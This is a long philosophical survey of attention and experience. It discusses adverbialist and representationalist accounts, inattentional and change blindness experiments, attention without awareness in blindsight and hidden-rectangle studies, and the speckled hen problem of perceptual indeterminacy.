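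The reply is consistent, but it makes the alert meditator hard to distinguish from a drowsy person. Husserl described a dull, sleepy consciousness in which everything is background. If nothing in it is more central than anything else, its structure is as flat as the alert meditator's. Watzl would then have to distinguish the two experiences by a difference in their parts, such as vividness. A philosopher who believes in an attentive mode can simply say that the meditator experiences everything in that mode and the drowsy person experiences nothing in it.

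Mitchell's main objection to Watzl concerns sudden captures of attention. Watzl suggests that a fire alarm stands out because hearing it involves a felt command to put the experience of the alarm at the centre of consciousness. Mitchell, developing a criticism made by Wu, imagines a person who sees a fire break out at the end of a corridor. If she feels any command, it is to get away from the fire, not to rearrange her own mind. He thinks attention is about giving priority to things in the world.

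The objection works against the felt command but not against the idea of centrality. An astronomer who points a telescope at the moon brings it to the middle of the image, though she may be interested only in the moon and not in the image. Similarly, a person who turns her attention to a fire might make her experience of it central without being interested in that experience. Mitchell considers an answer like this and replies that the rearrangement might then be only a later effect of attending. Watzl would say that attending consists in the rearrangement, and the fire example doesn't show which of them is right.

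### Focusing without a further mode

Stazicker (2011), in *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, defends William James's definition of attention as the focusing and concentration of consciousness. On this reading, attending consists in focusing perceptual experience and thought, and is not another mode of consciousness beside them.

Stazicker's main example is visual resolution. When you attend to something small, you see more specific properties of it. He holds that in such cases you attend partly by seeing those properties, and your seeing them consists partly in your attending. This is a change in what you see. Stazicker still belongs among the philosophers who locate the difference in how we experience things, because he thinks resolution doesn't account for all of the difference, citing experiments by Yeshurun and colleagues as evidence. He thinks the remaining part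 of the experience is cognitive and not strictly visual.

The woman without her glasses is a test case for this proposal, because she sees nothing more specific when she attends to the blur on her left. Stazicker can say that she focuses her thought on the blur, which seems right if she is wondering what it is. It is less plausible that thought accounts for every such case because, as Watzl points out, an explosion can capture a person's attention without her thinking about it.

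### Which light does she see attentively?

Mitchell describes attention as a change that qualifies the entire experience. Taken literally, this can't be right, for a reason familiar from the older dispute about perception. In 1975 Frank Jackson asked how an adverbialist can describe someone who senses a red square and a green circle. "She senses redly and squarely and greenly and circularly" applies equally to someone who senses a green square and a red circle. D'Ambrosio, in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism*, calls this the expressive problem.

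The adverbialist can combine the adverbs and say that she senses red-square-ly and green-circle-ly. But if "red-square-ly" is a single adverb with no meaningful parts, we can't explain why anyone who senses red-square-ly must also sense redly. D'Ambrosio calls this the inferential problem. Kriegel tries to solve it by treating sensing red-square-ly as a determinate of sensing redly, as scarlet is a determinate of red. Alex Grzankowski rejects this reply in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism* (2018). One difference is that a surface can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, whereas a person can sense red-square-ly and red-circle-ly at once.

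The same problem arises for attention with Chalmers's two lights. Suppose the observer sees both and attends only to the left one. If we say that she sees the lights attentively and inattentively, the description also fits an observer who attends only to the right one. If we instead say that she sees "left-light-attentively", we need a new adverb for everything she could attend to, and we lose the fact that seeing left-light-attentively and seeing right-light-attentively are both ways of attending. Mitchell avoids the problem by describing the mode as the selection of a particular item from the field, so his attentive mode has an object of its own and doesn't apply evenly to the whole experience.

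A better reply uses Donald Davidson's theory of adverbs. Davidson held that "Socrates ran swiftly" is about an event, which was a running by Socrates and was swift. D'Ambrosio gives an example that shows why events help. Suppose that John made one error that was horrible and unforgivable and another that was harmless and forgivable. If we say only that he erred horribly, unforgivably, harmlessly and forgivably, we can't tell which adverbs go together. We can tell if we count the errors and describe each one. For the two lights, we can similarly count two seeings, *e*₁ and *e*₂:

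∃*e*₁∃*e*₂ [Seeing(*e*₁) ∧ Of(*e*₁, left) ∧ Attentive(*e*₁) ∧ Seeing(*e*₂) ∧ Of(*e*₂, right) ∧ ¬Attentive(*e*₂)]

In words, the observer's seeing of the left light is attentive and her seeing of the right light is not. To describe the other observer, we exchange "left" and "right". We can also drop "Attentive(*e*₁)" from the formula to infer that she sees the left light, or drop "Of(*e*₁, left)" to infer that she sees something attentively. If she attends to both lights but more to the left one, we can replace the two clauses about attentiveness with *e*₁ > *e*₂, where > is Watzl's relation of being more central.

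This reply brings in two kinds of object, lights and seeings. The lights pose no problem, because adverbialists about attention still accept the objects people see. The seeings are events, which an adverbialist needs anyway, since a manner has to be the manner of something. These events aren't sense-data, because the observer's seeing of a red light isn't red, and she isn't looking at her seeing.

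Hallucination is a harder case, because if the observer hallucinates both lights, there is no light for either event to be of. Someone who is also an adverbialist about perception can say that one event is a sensing redly and leftwards, the other is a sensing redly and rightwards, and only the first is attentive. But it is then unclear why there are two events rather than one. If the answer is that there seem to be two lights, the adverbialist is using the apparent lights to count the events, after wanting to avoid relying on them. Gow (2023), in *Beyond adverbialism*, argues that Jackson's problem applies to the adverbialist's metaphysics as well as the wording. An adverbialist could answer that the two sensings have different causes in the brain, and that either could stop while the other went on. This is a reasonable start, though it means that how experience divides into events depends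 partly on neuroscience.

The problem returns when attention falls on only one feature of a thing. Suppose you see a red square beside a green circle and attend to the colour of the square but not its shape. Saying that you see the square attentively isn't precise enough, so we must distinguish seeing its colour from seeing its shape. But then there are four seeings, of red, green, squareness and circularity, and we again need to say which colour goes with which shape. The solution is to treat the seeing of red and the seeing of squareness as parts of one larger event, the seeing of the square, and say that only the first part is attentive. This also meets Watzl's objection from the thought about Rousseau. But the theory now has events, parts of events and a ranking of the parts, so it differs little from Watzl's.

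D'Ambrosio's *The Many-Property Problem is Your Problem, Too* solves Jackson's original problem differently. It treats "a red square and a green circle" as one complex adverb and uses accuracy to explain the inferences. Mary's sensing is accurate only if she sees a red square and a green circle, and in any situation where she does, she sees a red square. It follows that she senses a red square, much as anyone who seeks a book by Quine seeks a book. This solution doesn't work for attention. The observer's experience may be accurate in exactly the same situations whichever light she attends to, so the conditions of accuracy don't determine which light she is attending to.

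Rival theories of perception have trouble here too. Crane and Grzankowski, in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, point out that a representationalist can't explain the inferences by saying only that one content entails another. "Something is red" entails "something is red and 2 + 2 = 4", but visual experience doesn't present arithmetic. The representationalist has to say which entailments count, and Crane and Grzankowski think every leading theory takes some facts of this kind for granted. Jackson's problem is therefore a weak reason to prefer an account of attention in terms of content.

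### Turning the manner into a content

A representationalist can reply to any of these views that the supposed manner is something the experience represents. If the observer sees the left light attentively, her experience might represent the left light as attended. Speaks's objections to represented prominence apply to this reply, including the objection that such an experience could never be wrong. Speaks also raises a problem for philosophers who think contents have properties as parts and use contents to explain what experiences are like. They would explain the felt difference by citing a content that already has that difference as one of its parts.

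The reply also proves too much, because it could turn every manner of representing into content. Seeing rain and imagining rain are different ways of having rain in mind, but someone could insist that seeing presents the rain as seen and imagining presents it as imagined. Most representationalists don't want to get rid of every manner this way because, as Chalmers observed, they need some themselves. So being able to redescribe a manner as a content doesn't show that it is one. The redescription should at least allow the experience to be mistaken, as Koralus's account of salience does.

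Speaks proposes that attention has a phenomenal character separate from that of vision. He worries that this might let a representationalist dismiss any counterexample as a mere shift of attention, but he gives two reasons for thinking that it doesn't. We can hardly describe the shift between the crossing lines without mentioning attention, whereas we can easily describe a round coin that looks elliptical from an angle without mentioning it. We can also shift our attention from one line to the other at will, but we can't make the coin look elliptical without moving it or ourselves.

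These tests help identify differences due to attention, but they do not show that those differences are in how things are experienced. The cueing experiments depend on attention as much as the crossing lines do, yet the attended patch probably looks higher in contrast. To argue that some of the difference is in how things are experienced, we still need cases like the blurry room, in which attention moves and nothing seems to look different.

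### Does the manner explain anything?

Saying that the observer sees the left light attentively may seem an empty explanation of why it stands out. Mole and Henry face a similar complaint about attention in general, and reply that the manner in which something is done often explains the result. For example, haste explains why a proofreader missed three errors. In the same way, paying attention helps to explain the speed and accuracy of what someone does, whatever processes are going on in her. But explaining her performance doesn't explain what attending is like, since we could know that haste causes errors without knowing how it feels to hurry.

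Mole and Henry also say that an adverbialist should specify the attentive manner without presupposing the notion of attention. Stazicker comes closest to doing this for experience, because we can understand what it is to see more specific properties, or to think about what we see, before we have a theory of attention. Mitchell's terms "selection" and "drawing out" are nearly synonyms for attending. His account is informative mainly about the background, as in his claim that nobody is ever conscious only of what she is attending to. We can test that claim if we can find out what people experience outside attention.

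Watzl suggests that we know the relation of centrality from our own experience and can use that knowledge to fix what we mean by priority, even when the priority is unconscious. We might similarly fix what we mean by "oval" by looking at ovals, although some are too small to see. This partly answers the earlier worry that priority has no definition independent of attention, because a word can have a clear meaning without a definition. Watzl's suggestion doesn't explain why being central feels as it does.

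The structure explains why the harp recedes when the listener brings the strings forward, even if the harp sounds exactly as loud as before. Things stand out only by comparison with other things. On Watzl's view, the experience of the strings can't become more central than the experience of the harp without the harp becoming less central. If attention were only a mode, the listener could hear the strings attentively without any change in how she hears the harp. Mitchell can explain why the harp recedes only because his mode selects one thing from a background, which already makes it a relation between the parts of an experience.

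## Experience without attention and attention without experience

Mitchell thinks that people always experience something besides what they are attending to, so a listener who follows the strings still hears the harp in the background. Jesse Prinz's theory of consciousness rules out experience without attention. According to a review of his 2012 book *The Conscious Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory is that consciousness occurs when, and only when, a certain kind of representation becomes available to working memory. The representation has to combine several of a thing's properties as they appear from a particular point of view, and Prinz calls the process that makes it available "attention". If he is right, a listener who didn't attend to the harp at all wouldn't hear it, and one who hears it faintly must be attending to it a little.

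The neuroscientist Victor Lamme also thinks that attention determines what gets into working memory. But according to *Attention and Iconic Memory*, he holds that we are conscious of more than we attend to. Lamme thinks experience begins before attention selects anything, whereas Prinz thinks it begins only with that selection. It is hard to find out who is right, because people need working memory to tell an experimenter what they experienced.

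Adverbialism about attention leaves open whether we can experience things without attending to them. If seeing attentively is one way of seeing, there could also be inattentive seeing, but there needn't be any. Driving on the left is only one way of driving, yet everyone in a country may do it. Adverbialists also disagree about what attention is a way of doing. Locke took it to be a way of having conscious thoughts, which implies that we are conscious of everything we attend to. On Mole's theory, it is a way of using mental resources to perform a task. Some of those resources may work unconsciously, so the theory doesn't imply that we experience what we attend to.

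Watzl holds that the unattended parts of an experience are its periphery. But his ordering ranks only what a person's experience already contains, so it can't be used to determine whether a sound she is ignoring is in the periphery of her experience or outside it.

### Missing what is in plain view

In the 1970s Neisser and Becklen showed people three transparent videos, one on top of another. Two showed people passing basketballs, and the third showed a woman walking by with an umbrella. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, 79 per cent of those counting one team's passes missed the woman. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made a similar film in which either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. The gorilla was in view for five seconds. Participants missed the woman or the gorilla 46 per cent of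 the time.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock called the phenomenon *inattentional blindness*. In their experiments, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On one trial a small black square appeared next to the cross, and about 25 per cent didn't notice it. In some other experiments, more than 80 per cent missed the unexpected item. People sometimes missed shapes and words even at the centre of the visual field.

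*Change blindness* is a related effect. In 1997 Ronald Rensink and colleagues showed people a picture that kept alternating with an altered version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often had to see the pair ten to twenty times before they found the difference, even when it was large. In a 1998 experiment by Simons and Levin, a stranger stopped someone for a conversation. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different stranger took the first one's place. Many people kept talking without noticing the switch.

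Change blindness gives little support to the conclusion, drawn by many psychologists and philosophers, that we experience only what we attend to. To notice a change, you have to compare what you see now with what you saw a moment ago, and you could fail to compare them even if you had fully experienced both scenes. The changes people miss are also mostly ones that don't affect what is going on in the picture, so people may be conscious of the gist of a scene without attending to it.

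The gorilla experiment is better evidence, but about half the participants do see the gorilla, and people seldom miss their own names. Anyone who thinks that attention is necessary for experience has to say that the gorilla and the names attracted some attention when people noticed them. The experiments also catch participants by surprise, and Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, asks whether they miss things because they aren't attending to them or because they don't expect them.

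### Blindness, amnesia or agnosia

Someone who says she saw no gorilla may have had no experience of it. But Jeremy Wolfe and others have suggested that people experience such things and immediately forget them, which psychologists call *inattentional amnesia*. A third possibility is *inattentional agnosia*, in which people experience the gorilla in too unstructured a way to recognise that anything odd is there. For instance, they might see a dark patch among the players without seeing it as a separate figure.

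If the amnesia or the agnosia were complete, people would behave just as they would if they had seen nothing, and thinking back wouldn't help them tell the difference. Mole has defended another explanation of why people don't report the gorilla, based on the idea that we must attend to a thing to have thoughts about it such as "That's a gorilla". Someone who experienced the gorilla without attending to it couldn't then say there had been one.

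In 1999 Rees and colleagues used brain scans to argue that people who fail to notice words haven't simply forgotten them, because their brains responded no differently to words than to meaningless strings of letters. But people could have experienced the letters without reading them. Any argument from brain activity also requires us to know which activity accompanies experience. In 2020 Cohen, Ortego and colleagues found evidence that a signal researchers had taken for a sign of consciousness is instead a sign that people can report something.

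### The refrigerator light

You can't find out what you experience without attention by checking, because checking whether you are conscious of something means attending to it. If someone asks whether you can feel your shoes, you probably can, but the question has drawn your attention to your feet. The psychologist Julian Jaynes compared this kind of checking to asking a flashlight to search a dark room for something with no light shining on it.

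In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* (2007), Schwitzgebel tried to get round the problem with beepers. Twenty-one people wore a beeper for a few hours at a time during their day. It went off at unpredictable intervals, and they noted what they had been experiencing just before each beep. Some reported on all their experience, and others only on vision, touch, the far right of the visual field or the left foot. Schwitzgebel later questioned them at length. When people said they had had no visual experience, he asked whether a twin with no visual experience at all could have felt exactly the same at that moment.

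Of the 13 people who reported on vision, eight said they had been having some visual experience at every beep. The results were lower for the rest of experience:

| What people reported on | How often they reported experiencing it (median) |
|---|---|
| Vision in general | 100 per cent |
| The far right of the visual field | 63 per cent |
| Touch and bodily feeling in general | 76.5 per cent |
| The left foot | 49 per cent |

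The figure for the left foot is the middle of four very different results (16, 18, 80 and 92 per cent). At the start, 11 participants expected experience to extend well beyond attention and 10 expected it not to, but these expectations had little effect on what they reported. All but one were confident at least once that they had experienced something without attending to it. By the end, everyone thought that experience goes beyond attention but doesn't always include every sense.

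The beeper keeps people from creating an experience by looking for it, but they then have to rely on memory. If experience is rich and detailed, people may forget most of it within a second, as they lose track of details in the change-blindness experiments. They may also report experiences they didn't have. For example, a driver who remembers that there were trees on her left may wrongly infer that she was experiencing them. Schwitzgebel finds this second worry hard to dismiss, although he leans towards the view that experience is rich.

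He also notes that the participants' moderate view needs an explanation. If we experience some unattended things and not others, something other than focused attention must determine which ones we experience. He suggests that people may have a more diffuse kind of attention, or that intense concentration may take resources away from everything else. Prinz could accept the first suggestion, since an experience that depended on diffuse attention would still depend on attention.

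### What people can tell about things they missed

A person who says "no" when an experimenter asks if she noticed anything unusual may have seen nothing. She may also have seen something faintly but been too unsure to say "yes", or worried that saying "yes" would make her seem not to have been concentrating. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

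The first experiment was much like Mack and Rock's. People judged the arms of a cross, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared for a fifth of a second near one side of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told these 107 people about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on. Their guesses were right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

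Later experiments extended the result to other features and to a display in which a shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often moving squares bounced off the screen's edges. Sensitivity is measured by *d′*, which Koralus borrowed for his account of attention, and a value of zero means that people were only guessing.

| Unexpected item | Feature | *d′* of people who reported noticing nothing |
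|---|---|---|
| Line, shown for 0.2 seconds | Side | 0.51 |
| Line, shown for 0.2 seconds | Colour | 0.38 |
| Moving shape, in view for 5 seconds | Shape | 0.23 |
| Moving shape, in view for 5 seconds | Colour | 0.12 |
| Moving shape, in view for 5 seconds | Side | 0.03 (no better than chance) |

Even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance at saying which side the line had been on (*d′* = 0.34).

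Nartker and colleagues also asked some people whether they had noticed anything after a trial in which nothing unusual had appeared. This let them measure bias with the formula

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A positive *c* means people prefer to answer "no". In the last experiment, 71 per cent of people said "yes" when there had been an extra shape, and about 7 per cent said "yes" when there had not been one. These rates give a *c* of 0.45 and a *d′* of about 2. A group with the same sensitivity and no bias would say "yes" about 84 per cent of the time when the shape was there, so the proportion who seemed blind to it would fall from 29 per cent to about 16 per cent.

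These results count against complete amnesia, since people could still report some features afterwards, and against complete agnosia, because an odd colour or shape is enough to mark something as new. Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention degrades awareness but doesn't abolish it. However, each person gave only one answer, so some people may have been aware and others not. If about 27 per cent of the 107 people knew where the red line had been and the others guessed, the group would also be right 63.6 per cent of the time, and many of them could have seen nothing.

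Answering correctly about a thing also doesn't prove that someone experienced it. People with a condition called blindsight can answer questions about things they say they can't see. Nartker and colleagues accept that their results could reflect unconscious perception, but they think we should treat a deliberate judgement about a thing's features as evidence of conscious perception unless we have a good reason not to. Schwitzgebel had already objected to this kind of reasoning because the dispute is precisely about whether sensitivity to a thing amounts to experiencing it. One of the journal's reviewers thought the experiments support a modest but important conclusion about poor methods of collecting people's reports afterwards.

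The results don't refute Prinz either, even if all these people experienced the line. He can say that it briefly caught some of their attention. He makes the same reply to experiments in which people seem to take in the gist of a scene, or to recognise faces and animals, while they are busy with something else. The experimenters claim only that people do this in the *near* absence of attention. Prinz's reply is hard to test because psychologists have no way to establish that someone is paying no attention at all to a thing.

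### Crowded letters

Block answers by looking for things that we can't attend to, so that nobody can say they caught our attention. If you look at a cross on a page, you can identify a single T some distance to its right. The T becomes much harder to identify if it has an X close on either side, an effect called *crowding*. But if its neighbours are also Ts, you can see three Ts in a row and identify the middle one as a T. Block calls this *identity crowding*.

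In *The Grain of Vision and the Grain of Attention* (2012), Block argues that you can consciously see something you can't attend to. When letters are very close together, your attention can't pick out the middle one by itself. Block holds that you still consciously see it, because you can tell that it is there, distinguish it from the background and say what it is. He concludes that vision has a finer grain than attention.

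In separate replies the following year, Henry Taylor and Bradley Richards both accept that people don't attend to the middle letter as an object, but deny that people consciously see it as one. You may instead see a patch of texture full of T-like features, much as you can see that a distant field is full of grass without seeing any particular blade. Richards (2013), in *Identity-Crowding and Object-Seeing*, attributes people's correct answers to unconscious perception and thinks the rest of what the experience is like isn't perceptual.

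Block (2013), in *Seeing and Windows of Integration*, answers that when people consciously identify the letter, they attach properties to that particular letter, which they couldn't do if they saw only a texture. But seeing three Ts and knowing that one is in the middle might be enough to give the same answer. In a reply to Michael Tye, Block allows that singling out the letter may be partly unconscious, and he calls this the most controversial step in his argument. This is a large concession, because the textured-patch view also explains people's success partly by unconscious perception.

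A different response is that people attend to the row as a whole and see the letters as its parts. If attending to a whole is enough to experience its parts, identity crowding is compatible with the view that experience requires attention. But then we don't have to attend to each thing we see.

Even if Block is right about the letters, his argument doesn't count against Prinz's theory. People can report the middle T, so information about it must have been available to their working memory, and on Prinz's definition that is enough for attention. Block's example is a problem only for the view that seeing a thing requires singling it out.

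### Attention to things nobody sees

If Prinz's process always produces experience, or if attention is a way of being conscious, as Smithies holds, then nobody can attend to something without experiencing it. In 2006 Yi Jiang and colleagues showed erotic photographs to one eye and a more vivid image to the other, so that people saw only the vivid image. They then showed a small striped patch and asked which way it was tilted. According to Live Science, the 40 men and women who took part judged the patch more accurately when it appeared where the unseen picture had been. Whether a picture attracted or repelled their attention depended on the model's sex and on the viewer's sex and sexual orientation.

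Later work casts some doubt on effects of this kind. Novák, Bártová and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Bias and Recognition of Sexual Images*, showed 113 people visible erotic pictures and found no reliable shift of attention towards the pictures (*p* = 0.064). They concluded that the shift is very small, if it exists at all, or that the task measures it poorly.

A patient known as GY has blindsight. Damage to one side of his visual cortex left him without visual experience on his right side, but he can guess correctly about some of the things that appear there. Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz found that a cue in the blind area made GY respond faster to targets there, as cues do for people with normal sight. They took this as evidence that GY attended to things he wasn't conscious of.

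Mole objected in 2008 that GY may have attended only to a *place*. You could attend to the part of a page that falls on an eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, without attending to a mark printed there. Similarly, GY could have attended to a region on his right, and so responded faster to whatever appeared in it, without attending to the thing that appeared. The same objection applies to the unseen photographs.

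To answer Mole, Norman, Heywood and Kentridge, in *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness* (2013), relied on the finding that attention spreads more readily within an object than between objects. They showed ten people a grid of 22 by 22 striped patches. Some patches formed two rectangles, because their stripes were at right angles to the stripes around them. Every patch switched between vertical and horizontal every 30 milliseconds, so people saw only a flickering field of lines or crosses. A white disc flashed in one of the gaps in the grid, and then a red or green disc appeared. People pressed a button to report its colour, with these average times:

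- 456.7 milliseconds when the coloured disc appeared where the white one had been
- 482.9 milliseconds when it appeared elsewhere in the same rectangle
- 488.8 milliseconds when it appeared at the same distance but in the other rectangle

The six-millisecond difference between the last two figures is the important result (*p* = 0.008). It is small but typical of experiments with visible rectangles. Nobody mentioned rectangles when asked about the background. Norman and colleagues then revealed the trick and tested whether people could tell displays with rectangles from displays without them. They couldn't (average sensitivity was 0.01). The effect appeared again with 20 new people, who couldn't tell whether the two discs were in the same rectangle. Chou and Yeh (2012), in *Object-based attention occurs regardless of object awareness*, had reached a similar conclusion by hiding rectangles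 in another way.

Mole (2014), in *Attention to Unseen Objects*, withdrew his objection. He reasoned that if people had attended only to a place, the position of an invisible rectangle shouldn't have mattered. Because the rectangles determined which region people attended to, he saw no sense in denying that people attended to the rectangles.

It isn't clear that he had to concede. An unseen boundary could shape the region that someone attends to without itself being attended to. Norman and colleagues say in a note that they didn't try to separate attention to an object from attention that is directed at a place and spreads within the object's edges. So the experiment shows that the brain can use an object's shape to direct attention without the person being conscious of the object, but it is less clear that the person attends to the object itself.

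### What follows if people do attend to the rectangles

Smithies defines attention as what makes information fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action. If Mole's second thoughts were right, this definition would be wrong, because people couldn't use any information about the rectangles, even to guess that they were there. Any theory on which attending is a way of being conscious would also be wrong, including the version of Watzl's that Mole discusses, which explains attention by the centre and periphery of experience. Watzl's later theory is safer, because it allows one mental state to have priority over another even when neither is conscious.

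Prinz would face a different problem. Mole sees no reason to think that information about the rectangles was available to working memory, so attention can't be the process that makes information available to it. Prinz could keep the rest of his theory, that consciousness occurs when the right kind of representation becomes available to working memory, and he has offered to stop calling this process "attention" if the word misleads.

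Mole thinks the result favours theories that connect attention with agency, such as his own and Wu's. He adds that it can be literally true that a football team paid more attention to defence in the first half, although a team has no experiences. When a referee objected that this was a different use of the word "attention", Mole replied that the word can mean the same thing even when different processes are involved, as his adverbialism would lead us to expect.

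But the rectangles fit these theories badly too. On Mole's definition, a person attends by performing a task that she understands. The participants' task was to report the colour of a disc. The rectangles were irrelevant to it, and the participants could not have used an understanding of them without knowing they were there. Wu would have to say that people selected the rectangles to guide an action, but they acted only on the discs. If the spread of attention through an invisible rectangle counts as attending to the rectangle, then attention can occur without experience and without serving anything the person is doing. This would not surprise psychologists who think of attention as a brain process that speeds up some responses.

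Taylor (2015), in *Consciousness and the Heterogeneity of Attention*, argues that the debate over whether attention is enough for consciousness is stuck, and that more experiments won't settle it because the disagreement is about the concept of attention. This seems right about the rectangles, since both sides can agree that the rectangles affected people's responses and that nobody saw them, and disagree only about whether to call the effect attention. It seems less true of the gorilla, because the person counting passes either had some experience of the gorilla or had none, however we define attention.

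## How definite experience is with and without attention

A listener who attends to the strings may hear the harp less definitely, as a ripple of notes with no particular tune. If so, attention affects how exactly she hears the music as well as which parts of it she hears. Philosophers debated how exact experience is long before they linked the question to attention, and their standard example is a speckled hen.

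### The speckled hen

You glance in good light at a hen with 47 speckles on the side facing you. You see a lot of speckles, but the hen doesn't look to have exactly 47, or exactly 46 or 48. A. J. Ayer thought that in seeing the hen you are directly aware of a speckled sense-datum, and Gilbert Ryle asked him how many speckles the sense-datum has.

Either answer is awkward for the theory. If the sense-datum has 47 speckles, it has a property it doesn't seem to have, yet defenders of the theory held that sense-data are exactly as they seem. If it has many speckles but no particular number, it is a very odd object, since a jar of marbles, for example, always contains a definite number of marbles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* lists the apparent commitment to objects with indeterminate properties among the critics' main complaints.

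A sense-datum theorist could say that the sense-datum has 47 speckles and that you fail to notice some of them. Roderick Chisholm, who later became an adverbialist about perception, argued in 1942 that this misses the difficulty. Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes his remark that we can't make "a reliable judgment about what we do notice". You may notice every speckle and still not know how many there are. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, argue that the example discredits only the assumption that we can be certain of our introspective reports. A sense-datum theorist who gives up that assumption can keep a sense-datum with 47 speckles, but can no longer say that the sense-datum is just as it seems.

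For an adverbialist about perception, there is no speckled mental object, so there are no mental speckles to count. You sense "many-speckledly". This answer is incomplete, because the ways things happen are usually exact too. A slow walk has an exact speed, even though the word "slow" doesn't specify it. The adverbialist should therefore say that you sense in a definite way that doesn't correspond to any one number of speckles. You might sense in the same way whether the hen had 45 speckles or 50. Similarly, a car's fuel warning light is either on or off, but it is on for many different amounts of fuel.

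Representationalists have an easier time with the speckled hen, because a description can leave things out. A witness can accurately say that the hen had lots of speckles without giving a number, and experience might leave the number out too. But visual experience seems more like a photograph than a sentence, and a sharp photograph of the hen shows a definite number of speckles. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, traces the puzzle to the "pictorialist" assumption that we see general properties only by seeing more specific ones. Munton rejects this assumption, arguing that vision often picks up general information without picking up anything more specific.

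Fred Dretske and Michael Tye disagreed about whether you see each speckle on a hen. Dretske thought that you can see all 47 speckles without being aware that there are 47. Tye thought that you see the speckles together without seeing each one, and that you can't see a thing you can't attend to. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, thinks that each is right about some cases, using a flock of geese as an example. When the flock is very far away, you see a dark cloud and no geese. When it is a little nearer, you see dots that are too small and numerous for you to keep your eyes on any one of them, which fits Tye's account. Nearer still, you could attend to any goose, though not to all of them at once, and Dretske's account fits better. If there are only five geese close by, you may simply see five geese. So what you see varies with what you can attend to, even before you attend to any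 particular goose.

### Detail and univocality

*Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate* (Nave, 2021) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call experience determinate. An experience has *full detail* if it specifies every detail of what it presents. It is *univocal* if it presents one coherent version of the scene rather than several competing versions with different probabilities. For example, people looking at the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces see one or the other at a time, never a mixture. Your experience of the hen is univocal, since you definitely see a hen, but it lacks full detail.

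Nave explains the combination by perception's role in guiding action. People have to act immediately on the situation in front of them, and they can't split an action in proportion to the odds, for example by throwing an apple 60 per cent and eating it 40 per cent. So perception has to settle on one version of the situation. But most actions don't depend on the finest details, and settling those too would take the brain time and effort. Nave works within the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, with layers of prediction that run from fine patterns to general facts such as the presence of a wall. On this theory, the brain can settle on one answer at a general level while leaving the finer levels open.

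Our experience of things may lack detail even when we look straight at them. Nave describes a photograph of a brick wall in which a cigar sticks out from between the bricks. Most people don't see the cigar until someone points it out. In an experiment by David and colleagues, the expression on a face changed gradually while people watched it, and 85 per cent of them didn't notice. These examples are suggestive, but the people in the experiment may have experienced the earlier expression in detail and failed to compare it with the later one, as can happen in change blindness.

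If experience has so little detail, it is surprising that it seems to have so much. Nave explains this with a gradual version of the refrigerator light illusion, in which the light seems always on because it is on whenever you open the door. Whenever you want a detail, such as the shape of one letter on a page, you look for it and find it, so it seems to have been there all along. Edmund Husserl thought objects always appear this way, with more to see than we have seen so far, and called this "determinable indeterminacy".

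Indeterminacy also differs from vagueness. "Between three and nine kittens" is indeterminate because it doesn't give an exact number, but its limits are sharp. "Lots of kittens" is vague because it is unclear whether four would be enough. Most of the dispute about attention concerns how wide the limits are, not whether they are sharp.

### The proposal that attention makes experience more specific

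In 2010 Nanay proposed that attending to something makes the properties we perceive it as having more or less determinate. He thinks this happens whenever attention shifts, while Chalmers made the weaker claim that it happens in typical cases. On Nanay's proposal, when the observer of the two lights attends to the left one, she might go from experiencing it as red to experiencing it as a certain shade of red. Any such difference in content would stop the lights from being a counterexample to representationalism in the supervenience sense. The difference needn't explain why the attended light stands out, because supervenience requires only some difference in content.

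Stazicker uses the proposal to defend the accuracy of perception. Some scientists concluded from Carrasco's experiments that attention distorts what we see. Stefan Treue, for instance, wrote in 2004 that it emphasises relevant details even at the expense of a faithful picture. If they are right, attention seems a poor source of knowledge about the things we attend to. Stazicker replies that a thing can look two different ways without looking any way that it isn't. His argument starts from the limits of visual resolution:

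1. The processes of vision aren't sensitive to the finest details of a scene.
2. We visually experience a property only if those processes are sensitive to it.
3. So we visually experience determinable properties, and not the most exact properties that things have.

A wall that is exactly 100 feet long is also between 90 and 110 feet long, and between 95 and 120. Someone could therefore accurately see its length as falling in either range. Two walls of different lengths could also look the same without error, because both might be between 90 and 110 feet long. The attention experiments show the same pattern, since one patch looks different at different times and two different patches can look the same.

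The second premise is more open to question, because experience might be more exact than the information behind it, just as a kitchen scale with a crude sensor can display a weight to three decimal places. Stazicker would have to say that the extra exactness is not part of what we see. That seems reasonable if an experience of a property is supposed to tell us about the thing that has it, but a sense-datum theorist, who thinks that appearances belong to a private object, has no reason to accept it.

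Block objects that nothing could look rectangular-or-circular, and he compares such a look with one that covers a range of contrasts. Stazicker answers that a determinable property has a natural unity that a list of alternatives lacks. Lengths between 90 and 110 feet form a continuous range, and things that have them resemble each other in length, whereas rectangles and circles have no such connection.

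Stazicker goes further and claims that conscious seeing sometimes consists partly in attending. Arguments for and against this claim usually run into trouble because they use the same reports as evidence of what people experience and of what they attend to. In *Attention, visual consciousness and indeterminacy* (2011), Stazicker makes this criticism of the traditional arguments for the claim and of Block's argument against a related claim. Block had argued that people consciously see more than they have access to in thought.

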